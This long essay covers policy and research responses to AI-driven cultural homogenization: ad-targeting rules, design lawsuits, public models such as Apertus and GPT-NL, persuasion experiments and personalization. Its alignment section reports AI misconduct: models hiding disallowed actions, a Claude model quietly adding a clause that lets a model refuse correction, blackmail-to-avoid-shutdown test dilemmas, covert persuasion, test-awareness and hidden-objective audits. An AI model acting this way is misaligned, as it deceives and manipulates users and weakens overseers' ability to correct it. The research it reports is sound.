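The Digital Fairness Act would ban ads based on profiling when a firm is reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The impact assessment's preferred option also included a general ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the ad-targeting article omits it, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out.

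Limits on ad targeting reduce the revenue from each view, but more views still bring more money. A saucepan ad can be placed next to a cooking video without any profile of the viewer, and the cook can still earn more by dragging out the video.

An ordinary tax on advertising revenue has the same weakness. Maryland taxes digital advertising at 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's global revenue. Suppose a feed tuned for watch time earns 100 and a calmer one earns 90. A 10% tax leaves 90 and 81, so the firm still prefers the first. A 50% tax would leave the first feed with 50, less than a subscription service that earned 60 and didn't owe the tax. A tax would therefore have to be high enough to make firms change their business model, or rise with the hours each user spends on the service.

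### Suing over design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million. She testified that she used social media for up to 16 hours a day as a teenager. Her lawyers focused on how the companies designed their services, and showed the court a 2015 document in which Meta staff discussed exploiting teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain users. 张 also reports that four states, including California and Colorado, are demanding $1.4 trillion from Meta.

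The award is tiny for these companies. Meta alone had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, or $6 million every 16 minutes. But many such verdicts could make some designs unprofitable, and settlements can bring changes without a verdict. TikTok recently settled a case in Alabama, though Commission officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

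Liability is suited to injuries that a court can trace to one person. Nobody can sue over songs becoming more alike, so lawsuits will affect culture only if the changes companies make to prevent injuries also happen to change what spreads.

### Letting users choose the ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one ranking that doesn't use profiling, but this isn't enough if the app keeps switching users back to the profiled feed. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of a non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram. According to Osborne Clarke, the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act raised the broader option of letting people choose the criteria for their recommendations.

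User choice avoids having a regulator decide what people should see. But, like small experiments on feeds, it gives creators little reason to change their work unless many people use it.

### How the rules can fail

Firms can comply with a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. If a law forbids ranking by watch time, a platform can rank by how likely people are to return the next day. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe how the Act would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines its digital fairness rules. Domínguez de Olazábal still fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy people until politicians weaken the law. She also warns that firms could use the off switch as a defense for manipulative features.

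Lobbying can weaken a rule while it is being drafted. In early 2025 the Commission was considering off-by-default settings and a right to opt out of algorithmic recommendations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*. It also covers a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on technology companies' efforts to weaken or stop the Digital Fairness Act. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* says TikTok argued for the term "persuasive design" and for duties that depend on a firm's size and audience. The final proposal has an off switch, but the timing alone doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change.

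Moving abroad is less of a loophole, because the Act would apply to any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). But creators who make videos for a worldwide audience will still follow the ranking that most of that audience sees.

In the United States, the main obstacle to such regulation is the First Amendment, because platforms argue that ranking posts is a form of speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law on minors' feeds stand but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. Free speech is also an issue in Europe. France's parliament voted in July 2026 to bar under-15s from social media, but the Constitutional Council sent the law back over free expression, privacy and age checks.

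Lawmakers often protect only children, which is more popular and easier to defend in court. This leaves the main incentive behind cultural drift in place. If under-16s account for 10% of a platform's viewing and get a gentler ranking, the cook still earns most of her money from adults whose feeds reward stalling. The children's feed then has to draw on the videos she made for those adults.

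## Building public-service and non-commercial AI

Rules on business models can restrain commercial services, but people still have to get their AI from those services. A government, university or charity could instead fund AI that doesn't depend on holding people's attention, as many countries do with public broadcasters.

### The case for a public supplier

A public supplier could serve people whom firms have little reason to serve. About 60,000 people speak Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, and nearly all of them also speak German, so a firm gains few customers by improving its model's Romansh. The Swiss public model Apertus now translates into Romansh much better than before. The language's umbrella organization says its own translation system helped, as persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026) reports.

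Regulators can also compare commercial services with a public one. If a non-profit companion chatbot had shorter conversations and equally satisfied users, a firm would find it harder to argue that users want its long conversations. A fully open model is useful for research even if hardly anyone talks to it. Researchers could trace where in training Olmo 3 lost its variety only because its developers had released a copy from each stage.

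The other argument is insurance. If commercial services filled up with ads or dropped a language, a country with a working alternative could switch to it. But companies already give away strong models. The French company Mistral released one with a trillion parameters in October, according to WATTBA's *Mistral maakt reusachtig AI-model vrij beschikbaar, sterk in programmeren en beveiliging* (2026). A country could keep a copy of such a model, so it mainly needs the staff and computers to run and adapt it. Training a national model from scratch insures against the narrower risk that companies stop releasing good ones.

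### What it takes to change culture

A public model can affect culture only if it is good enough, people use it, and its output differs from what they would otherwise get. Suppose every commercial chatbot writes the same wedding toast and a public one writes a completely different toast. If 0.1% of couples use the public one, the effective number of toasts rises from 1 to 1.01. If 20% use it, the number reaches 1.65. If 20% use it but half of its toasts match the commercial one, the number reaches only 1.38.

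### Three projects in late 2026

The Swiss model Apertus comes from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing center, with the telecom company Swisscom as a partner (Swiss AI Initiative). The research organization TNO, the education IT cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute are building the Dutch model GPT-NL. Prelude is the first model from OpenEuroLLM, an EU-co-funded consortium whose stated aims include preserving linguistic and cultural diversity.

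| | Apertus | GPT-NL | Prelude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About CHF 20 million for the wider Swiss AI Initiative, plus computer time | €13.5 million | €37.4 million for the whole consortium |
| Training text | More than 1,000 languages | About 540 billion tokens, used three times | About 10 trillion tokens, 80% of them English, math and code |
| Openness | Data, code and weights | Code and part of the data; weights under a controlled license | Data, code, weights and training logs, with some data still to come |
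| Quality | Weak on some key tasks | Better than GPT-3 at summaries | Close to other fully open models of its size in English |
| Use | More than four million downloads | Four partners testing a beta in June | Released on December 3; not yet an assistant |

None of these projects reaches nearly as many people as commercial services do. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. The download figure for Apertus in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) is hard to compare with OpenAI's user count, because one download can serve a whole office or go unused.

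GPT-NL's pilots are small. According to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), one pilot tests the model in Gem, a chatbot that nearly 30 Dutch municipalities use and that handled almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users starts just one conversation a week, ChatGPT handles 70,000 conversations in 35 seconds. Even TNO's staff follow the rule "Copilot, unless", which makes Microsoft's assistant the default and leaves GPT-NL for sensitive work.

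The Dutch team behind GPT-NL isn't trying to compete for casual users. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026) describes a model for professional settings that can struggle without clear input. Its product manager, Saskia Lensink, treats "good enough" as a strategy and says a sovereign model that no one uses is irrelevant. This may be sensible on a budget of €13.5 million, but it means people will seldom use GPT-NL to write toasts or stories.

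It could still influence official prose. Another pilot tests GPT-NL in a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters about matters such as debts and benefits. People read those letters even if they have never chosen a chatbot. Putting public AI into workplaces is probably easier than persuading millions of people to switch. The Swiss canton of Ticino already uses a fine-tuned Apertus for in-house translation. The Dutch government planned a broad rollout of its own chat tool for civil servants in the second half of 2026, according to *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026).

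Public projects also lack the stream of user reactions that helps companies improve their models. Apertus has found a partial substitute in Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton that lets users volunteer feedback for the Apertus researchers (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)).

### What public broadcasting suggests

Public broadcasting is the closest thing to a long trial of this idea. Its economic case goes back to Peter Steiner's *Program Patterns and Preferences* (1952), which explains why competing radio stations can all play the same thing. Suppose 80 of 100 listeners want pop, 20 want folk, and there are three stations. If all three play pop, each gets about 27 listeners, and none will switch to folk because that would bring only 20. A public folk station would add variety without taking listeners from the others.

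Real public stations don't always fill such gaps. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel compared American radio markets in *Public Radio in the United States* (1999) and found that public stations crowded out commercial ones in large markets, especially in classical music and, to a lesser extent, jazz. Most of the subsidies went to stations with no commercial competitor in their format, but about a quarter went to stations that had one.

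Public media don't generally seem to crowd out commercial media. In *Crowding out* (2020), Annika Sehl, Richard Fletcher and Robert Picard examined markets across the 28 countries then in the EU and found little or no evidence that public media harm commercial television or online news. The comparison could miss some harm, because a rich country can afford both strong public media and strong commercial media.

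It is harder to test whether public broadcasters raise the standard of private ones, because few countries have ever abolished a public broadcaster. In *What If There Were No BBC Television?* (2014), Patrick Barwise and Picard modelled what would happen without BBC television and estimated that investment in new British programs would fall by 25% to 50%. The estimate depends on their assumptions about how much more commercial channels would earn and spend.

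There is better evidence that public broadcasting can inform people. In *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013), Stuart Soroka and colleagues used surveys from six countries to compare otherwise similar people who watched public or commercial news. Public news generally left people knowing more about current affairs, but not in every country. The differences between countries were related to the public broadcaster's legal independence, public share of funding and audience size.

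Steiner's argument applies poorly to chatbots. A radio station can play only one song at a time, but the same model can write a pop lyric for one person and a folk ballad for the next. Chatbots' output lacks variety because models share quirks and are trained on too little text from some communities, and public ownership fixes neither problem by itself. Early public broadcasters often had a national audience to themselves, while GPT-NL has to compete with the world's largest technology companies from the start. Anyone can watch a broadcast and complain about it, but a chatbot's answers are private, so a slant is harder to notice without an audit.

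The radio result suggests spending first where a public assistant would duplicate the least of what people can already get. *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?* (Ledoux-Beaugrand, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and its rivals already have a good command of Dutch, though they don't always grasp its cultural context. A general Dutch assistant would therefore partly duplicate existing ones, while a Romansh assistant would duplicate much less.

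### What a funder could pay for

**Training a full model** is the most expensive choice, and the costs continue after launch. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) notes that €13.5 million can't cover the continued investment needed to compete with leading models. The best reason to train from scratch is to try methods that commercial developers have little incentive to try. Annotation-anchored training is a good candidate because it preserved most of a small model's variety and has to be built in from the start. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* mentions a follow-up with 32 billion parameters, and testing the method on a model of that size would show whether it still works.

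**Post-training an open model.** GPT-NL (2026) shows how much less computing fine-tuning takes than training a base model. Its main training made three passes over the data, each using 88 chips for about a month and a half, for a total of roughly 285,000 chip-hours. Fine-tuning used 32 chips for about 12 hours, or 384 chip-hours, around a seven-hundredth as much. The comparison leaves out failed runs and the work of writing examples, but a funder who starts from someone else's base model can spend far more of the budget on people. The size of that model matters, since Mistral's trillion parameters would fill the memory of at least 13 of those chips even at one byte each.

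**Data and archives.** Text that anyone may use can also influence commercial models, which are the ones most people talk to. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a public corpus containing 36 billion Dutch tokens that no other training collection had. The national library, KB, gave GPT-NL copyright-free Dutch works and received a say in the project's development.

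Paying creators can conflict with this wider reach. Dutch news publishers and the news agency ANP supplied more than 20 billion tokens to GPT-NL (Silicon Canals), and data providers receive a share of its license fees. This arrangement is fairer to journalists than taking their work without permission, but it doesn't put their archives into the other models that Dutch people use.

Archives also can't replace good examples for post-training, where much of the variety disappears. GPT-NL's annotators had written about 10,000 examples by March. At an assumed €30 each, 10,000 examples would cost €300,000, about 2% of the project's budget. Examples written by people with different tastes and dialects would probably increase variety more than another large collection of web pages.

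**A public recommender.** Public broadcasters already have streaming services and audiences, so a new way of ranking programmes could change what people see without anyone downloading a new app. A broadcaster could also try the ranking in some regions for a year to see how producers respond, which research on feeds has not yet tested. The ranking would affect only the broadcaster's own catalogue.

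**Access with conditions.** A school system could buy a commercial service on condition that the supplier doesn't train it to prolong conversations and lets auditors test it. Buyers have more bargaining power if they can switch suppliers. The German company Hetzner began renting out four open models from its European data centers on December 1, one of them for less than its Chinese maker charges (WATTBA's *Hetzner verhuurt open AI-modellen vanuit Europa, goedkoper dan de maker zelf* (2026)). But a supplier can meet these conditions in schools without changing its consumer product.

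A funder with a few million euros should start with openly licensed data, human-written examples and post-training for communities that companies serve badly. A recommender trial is also worth funding if a public broadcaster is willing to take part. Building a full model makes sense for a funder who can commit for a decade or who wants to test a training method that requires one.

### How public AI can go wrong

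Governments can use public media for their own ends. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012), Ruben Durante and Brian Knight found that Italian public television news moved to the right after the center-right won the 2001 election. Some viewers responded by switching channels, but people who use a public chatbot at work may not be able to switch. The Dutch interior ministry paid for three of GPT-NL's first five pilots, which gives the developers a reason to please the ministry. GPT-NL's Content Board is a partial check on that influence, but it represents the organizations that supply the text rather than the people who will read the answers.

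A project can also gain prestige even if few people use it. Announcing a national model is quick, but keeping it useful takes years of tedious and expensive work. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advised GPT-NL, says in TNO's report that the Netherlands often finds the starting capital for such projects but much less often the money for the next step. Funders should decide in advance how much use would justify continuing, and count regular users instead of downloads.

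Public developers rely on commercial technology too. Prelude closely follows the design of Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This dependence is mild, since Alibaba can't take back a published design. GPT-NL and Prelude also both used American chips, which is a more serious dependence. An export ban could delay their successors for years, though it wouldn't stop the finished models from running.

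Public models may also share the quirks of private ones. OpenEuroLLM assembled Prelude's data largely from existing collections, including one that the chipmaker Nvidia built for its own models. Another collection is synthetic, and if such text is translated from English, a model can learn Danish words from it without training on anything a Dane wrote.

GPT-NL has more control over its sources, but much of its text isn't Dutch either. The public corpus has about 207 billion tokens of English, 232 billion of code, and 48 billion of German and Danish. Even with the 20 billion tokens of news added, only about a tenth of the total would be Dutch. Annotators wrote about 3 million of the roughly 170 million tokens in the fine-tuning set. If other models generated much of the rest, GPT-NL may have picked up their tendencies despite being trained from scratch.

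The benchmarks these projects report wouldn't reveal this. Prelude's benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reading and grammar, and GPT-NL's developers compare its summaries with reference versions. A model could do well on all of these and still write the same toast as other models. Before paying for a launch, a funder should test the model against the earlier checklist for new models.

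## Using alignment work against deliberate cultural influence

A ministry can slant a public chatbot as easily as a company can slant a commercial one, so changing who owns a model doesn't prevent goal-directed influence. *Alignment* research addresses such influence more directly by trying to give AI systems the goals and values their developers intend, and to detect when a system has others. How much that helps depends on whether the goal behind the influence comes from the model, its developer or a user.

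### Whose aim it is

A model might have an aim that nobody gave it. Models sometimes act against their developers' wishes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. But there is no good evidence yet that a model has tried to change human culture for its own ends.

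An anecdote from December 2026 comes closest to deliberate cultural influence by a model. Lundqvist (2026), an AI safety researcher, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help write documents that would train a model to accept correction by people even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that let the model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent, and didn't mention the clause in its summary of the documents. Claude later suggested that it had probably copied common wording, and Lundqvist doesn't accuse it of scheming. The case still matters because models now write some of the text that trains other models, and a value could spread that way without anyone choosing it.

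In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, thought most language models of the time were fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. For now, deliberate influence is more likely to come from people than from the models themselves.

Some of those people build models or make rules for them. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, openly require services to uphold "core socialist values". So there is strong evidence that developers and states build aims into models, but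 much weaker evidence that those aims have changed a culture.

An operator or user can also direct a model with no agenda of its own to promote theirs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The model may be honest throughout and still advance the aims of the campaign using it.

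### How far a chatbot can move people

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI persuades when someone instructs it to. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

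| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have won by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

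AI also affected what people did with their money. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

Most of this had faded among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision about donating.

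These participants had agreed to discuss politics for about 15 minutes. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

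Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of opinion, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which just reached statistical significance, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

The covert version had few chances to argue for basic income, which it brought up in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt it. But lack of exposure can't fully explain the result, because people with more openings for the subject weren't more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

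Timing slightly exaggerates the difference between the open and covert effects. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, which is larger than the overall covert effect but still less than a third of the open one.

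A company that uses covert persuasion may also lose customers. People who used the covert version rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it. But they used it about as much as before, so a company that badly wanted the influence might take that risk.

A writing assistant can influence users' opinions on a subject without having to raise it, because the user has already chosen it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), from Mor Naaman's group at Cornell Tech, describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey about social media immediately afterward. It ran on a model from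 the GPT-3 era, and the study did not measure how long the effect lasts.

An assistant can also change what readers take from a text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote a paragraph about a political proposition and then edited an AI-written one until it reflected their view. More than 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones came from AI. Their impressions of the same people and opinions differed systematically between the two versions, even though the writers had approved the AI versions. This matters for culture as much as persuasion does, because readers can pick up only the opinion they perceive in the text.

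### What single opinions don't show about culture

The persuasion experiments count only the people who talked to the AI, but culture also depends on what those people pass on. Suppose a chatbot persuades 100 people, who persuade 50 of their friends, who persuade 25 more, and so on. The total approaches 200, twice what an experiment would count. If each round were 90% as large as the one before, the total would approach 1,000. Friends might also argue people out of what the chatbot told them, in which case the experiment would overstate the effect.

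The 1.9 points that remained months later are a better guide to cultural drift than the original 12.9. Repetition might sustain an effect. Velez and colleagues saw no sign of a buildup over eight weeks of weekly surveys, but that is short compared with the years in which a teenager's tastes form.

Policy opinions are also an unusual part of culture, because people know they are contested and may have arguments ready. People are less likely to guard against a homework helper that treats rhyming verse as a little childish. After ten years of using it, students might write almost no rhyme, and a survey about basic income wouldn't detect the change. To study this kind of influence, researchers would need to give schools or towns different assistants for a year or more and compare what people make as well as what they believe.

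### Training a model on principles

Developers often start by writing down how a model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic intends for Claude, including not manipulating people, protecting their ability to reason for themselves, and being wary of flattening the world's diversity. The document affects users only as far as training makes Claude act on it.

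*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training a model to behave well. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about the ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

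The researchers then used examples that looked quite different from the test, with a user facing the dilemma and Claude giving advice. Three million tokens of advice reduced misbehavior to about 1%, a level that had needed about 85 million tokens of the look-alike dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as misbehavior was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

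In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate tests, the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Seven months later, Lindsey, who works at the same company, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw the most obvious training barely carry over. Lindsey's warning is more relevant to culture, because the dilemmas tested only blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, and a model that has learned to avoid these may still nudge every novelist toward the same ending.

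### Testing for slant and hidden aims

Covert influence has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. Velez and colleagues suggest giving a chatbot the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers become more politicized. In their experiment, basic income came up in 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who read 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. The auditor would still need an unmodified model for comparison, since an ordinary chatbot sometimes mentions basic income too. Asking directly about jobs and welfare would be quicker. A slant in taste is harder to test for because people seldom agree on a neutral answer.

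Good tests would also speed up repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents need a score to work on, and there is no accepted benchmark for whether a model steers people's tastes. If someone builds one, part of it should stay secret, as should the questions in an audit of variety.

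*Hidden-objective audits* look for an aim that a model conceals. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a roundup of research from March 2025, the team that failed had only the access a paying customer would have. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal features worked best.

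This result is a problem for anyone auditing a commercial chatbot from outside, because they usually have only ordinary access. According to the roundup, the exercise was easier than a real case in one respect, because the researchers had planted the objective with purpose-written documents, which left a trail, whereas a real aim could arise from many scattered influences.

*Interpretability* research studies what happens inside a model. Lindsey thinks it is becoming more necessary because models can now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward immediate safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to practical uses.

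In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in ordinary sentences. They train another copy to rebuild the activations from that description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried useful information. Individual sentences can still be false, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

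Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model that recognizes a test for political slant might answer more evenly than usual, so auditors should include questions copied from everyday use. The method also helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to its training data. Outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial model, but a regulator or university could now use the versions the researchers released for popular open models.

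### Traits that pass through training data

Checking a model's training text may not be enough, because a trait can pass through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

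Number sequences can pass a preference for owls from one copy of a model to another because both copies start from nearly the same internal settings. Training one copy to imitate the other's output, on any subject, tends to move its settings in the same direction as the other's. Filtering out texts about owls doesn't prevent this, because the number sequences don't mention owls.

A developer could unknowingly pass on a political slant or a narrow taste in fiction in the same way as a harmless liking for owls. To guard against this, the developer can record which model wrote each batch of training data and test that model's preferences before using its output. If that model shares a base model with the one being trained, the developer can also train a comparison model on similar data from an unrelated model. If only the model trained on the related model's data picks up the trait, the data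 probably carried it. A community that retrains an open model on answers from a closely related model should take the same precautions.

### Where alignment stops helping

Even if all these tools worked perfectly, a model would still serve its developer's cultural aims. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the specification. The method substantially reduced misbehavior in dilemmas like the blackmail one, but it would work just as well for a government that wanted a chatbot to describe foreign novels as decadent. An audit for unintended aims would find nothing wrong, because the government intended the bias. Publishing the specification lets outsiders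 object to it and test whether the model follows it, but doesn't give them a say in its contents.

Alignment training doesn't reliably stop operators either. The assistant in the covert persuasion experiment ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers picked partly because they were good at taking openings to argue. It is debatable whether a passing argument about basic income counts as manipulation, but the users didn't know anyone had ordered it. Developers could train models to refuse such instructions or disclose them. A rule that only forbids false statements would do much less, because true claims persuaded people about as well as false ones and a campaign can choose which true claims to make.

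Stricter refusals also have a drawback. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer who decides which positions its models will argue for can give one side of a contest an advantage, even if both sides have equal access.

Well-behaved models can also shift culture together without anyone intending it. Many of the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used to improve Claude's character showed good "mental health", including setting healthy boundaries and managing self-criticism. Setting boundaries is sensible advice in many families, but in others a person who has quarrelled with a brother would ask an uncle to settle it. If several developers train their models on similar stories, millions of people may get kind, honest advice about boundaries, and fewer will ask a relative to mediate. Alignment training would then add shared quirks to the narrowing that post-training already causes.

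Removing bad aims also leaves the other causes of drift in place. Feeds can fill with insults, shopping assistants can favor AI-written prose, and chatbots can flatter users without any hidden agenda. An auditor who searched for one would find nothing, and the drift would continue.

Alignment could do more than remove bad aims. A model that aimed to support its users' autonomy could weaken all four drivers of cultural drift. Asked for a wedding toast, it would first ask about the couple and then offer several different drafts, which would weaken shared quirks. An assistant choosing books would follow the reader's own reasons and be less swayed by familiar AI phrasing. A companion chatbot would encourage a lonely user to call a friend, even if that ended the conversation. Any of these systems would refuse to argue covertly for a client.

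This is a good reason to include autonomy in a model's training, and it would cost a developer little to begin. But it wouldn't help with the many recommenders that only predict clicks and have no character to train. A chatbot responding to one couple's request also has no information about the ten thousand others who just received a similar toast, so it needs randomness or data about the wider population in addition to this training. The developer also decides how much weight to give autonomy when it conflicts with revenue, and may give it less after losing subscribers to a more flattering rival.

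Respect for autonomy also may not carry over from the conversations used in training to the many small choices that shape taste. A developer could test this by giving randomly chosen groups of users a model trained to respect autonomy and giving the rest the ordinary one. After six months, the developer could compare how varied each group's unaided writing had become, since a model can sound respectful of people's independence while their work grows more alike.

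## Personalizing AI culture without splitting the audience

Personalization seems like a natural remedy for homogenization, because an assistant that follows each user's tastes would give different people different things. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for it, but also warns that shared reality and common knowledge may erode if everyone's assistant fits only their own preferences. Sarkar (2026), in *Filter Babel*, imagines an extreme case in which a woman called Maya loves a novelist nobody else has heard of, because an AI system invented him for her alone.

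### Variety within and between people

A forest can be varied because every plot contains many species, or because each plot contains different ones. Ecologists separate these with three measures, which *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) defines for communities of species. They work equally well for people and genres:

- *Alpha diversity* is the variety in one person's cultural diet, averaged over people.
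- *Beta diversity* is the variation between people's diets.
- *Gamma diversity* is the variety of everything these people consume, pooled together.

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains that gamma = alpha × beta when all three are effective numbers. To get alpha, an auditor averages the Shannon entropies of people's diets and takes the exponential of that average, as in the Vendi score. Dividing gamma by alpha then gives beta, which ranges from 1, when everyone has the same diet, to the number of people, when their diets have nothing in common.

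Take three people and three genres:

| What they listen to | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears only pop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone hears pop, folk and jazz equally | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| One hears only pop, one only folk, one only jazz | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An audit of the total alone would give 3 for both of the last two groups, even though the people in one could talk about any album together and those in the other have no music in common. Measuring beta alone isn't enough either, because beta is 1 both when everyone hears everything and when everyone hears only pop.

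### Why tailoring can beat random variation

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 research teams searching for the best approach to a problem. An approach consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and in the main runs the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a change that helps one team can hurt another. In each round, a team copies its most successful neighbor, tries changing one decision itself, or asks an AI that can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. The team keeps a change only if it improves the team's results.

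The researchers compared three kinds of AI. A uniform AI gave every team the ten decisions of the current best team. A randomized AI gave them the ten decisions of a team drawn at random from the top tenth. A personalized AI told each team which one of its own ten decisions to change, given everything else the team was doing.

Uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches during the search by 25% on average. It improved the final results only when the AI's ten decisions depended little on the other ten, and mostly when teams used it in moderation. Randomized advice helped under much the same conditions. Personalized advice helped on a wider range of problems, and teams that used it sparingly stayed as varied as teams without AI, or slightly more so.

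Personalized advice works better because it fits the team receiving it. Suppose the best team's method for predicting a drug's effects works because that team has complete patient records. A team with patchy records gains nothing by copying that method, and drawing a method at random from the top ten teams only changes which unsuitable method it gets. In another test, the AI again copied all ten decisions from another team, but chose a team whose decisions would suit the one asking, and this also worked much better than uniform advice. When the two halves of the problem were completely independent, fit with the other half no longer mattered, and randomized advice did slightly better than personalized advice.

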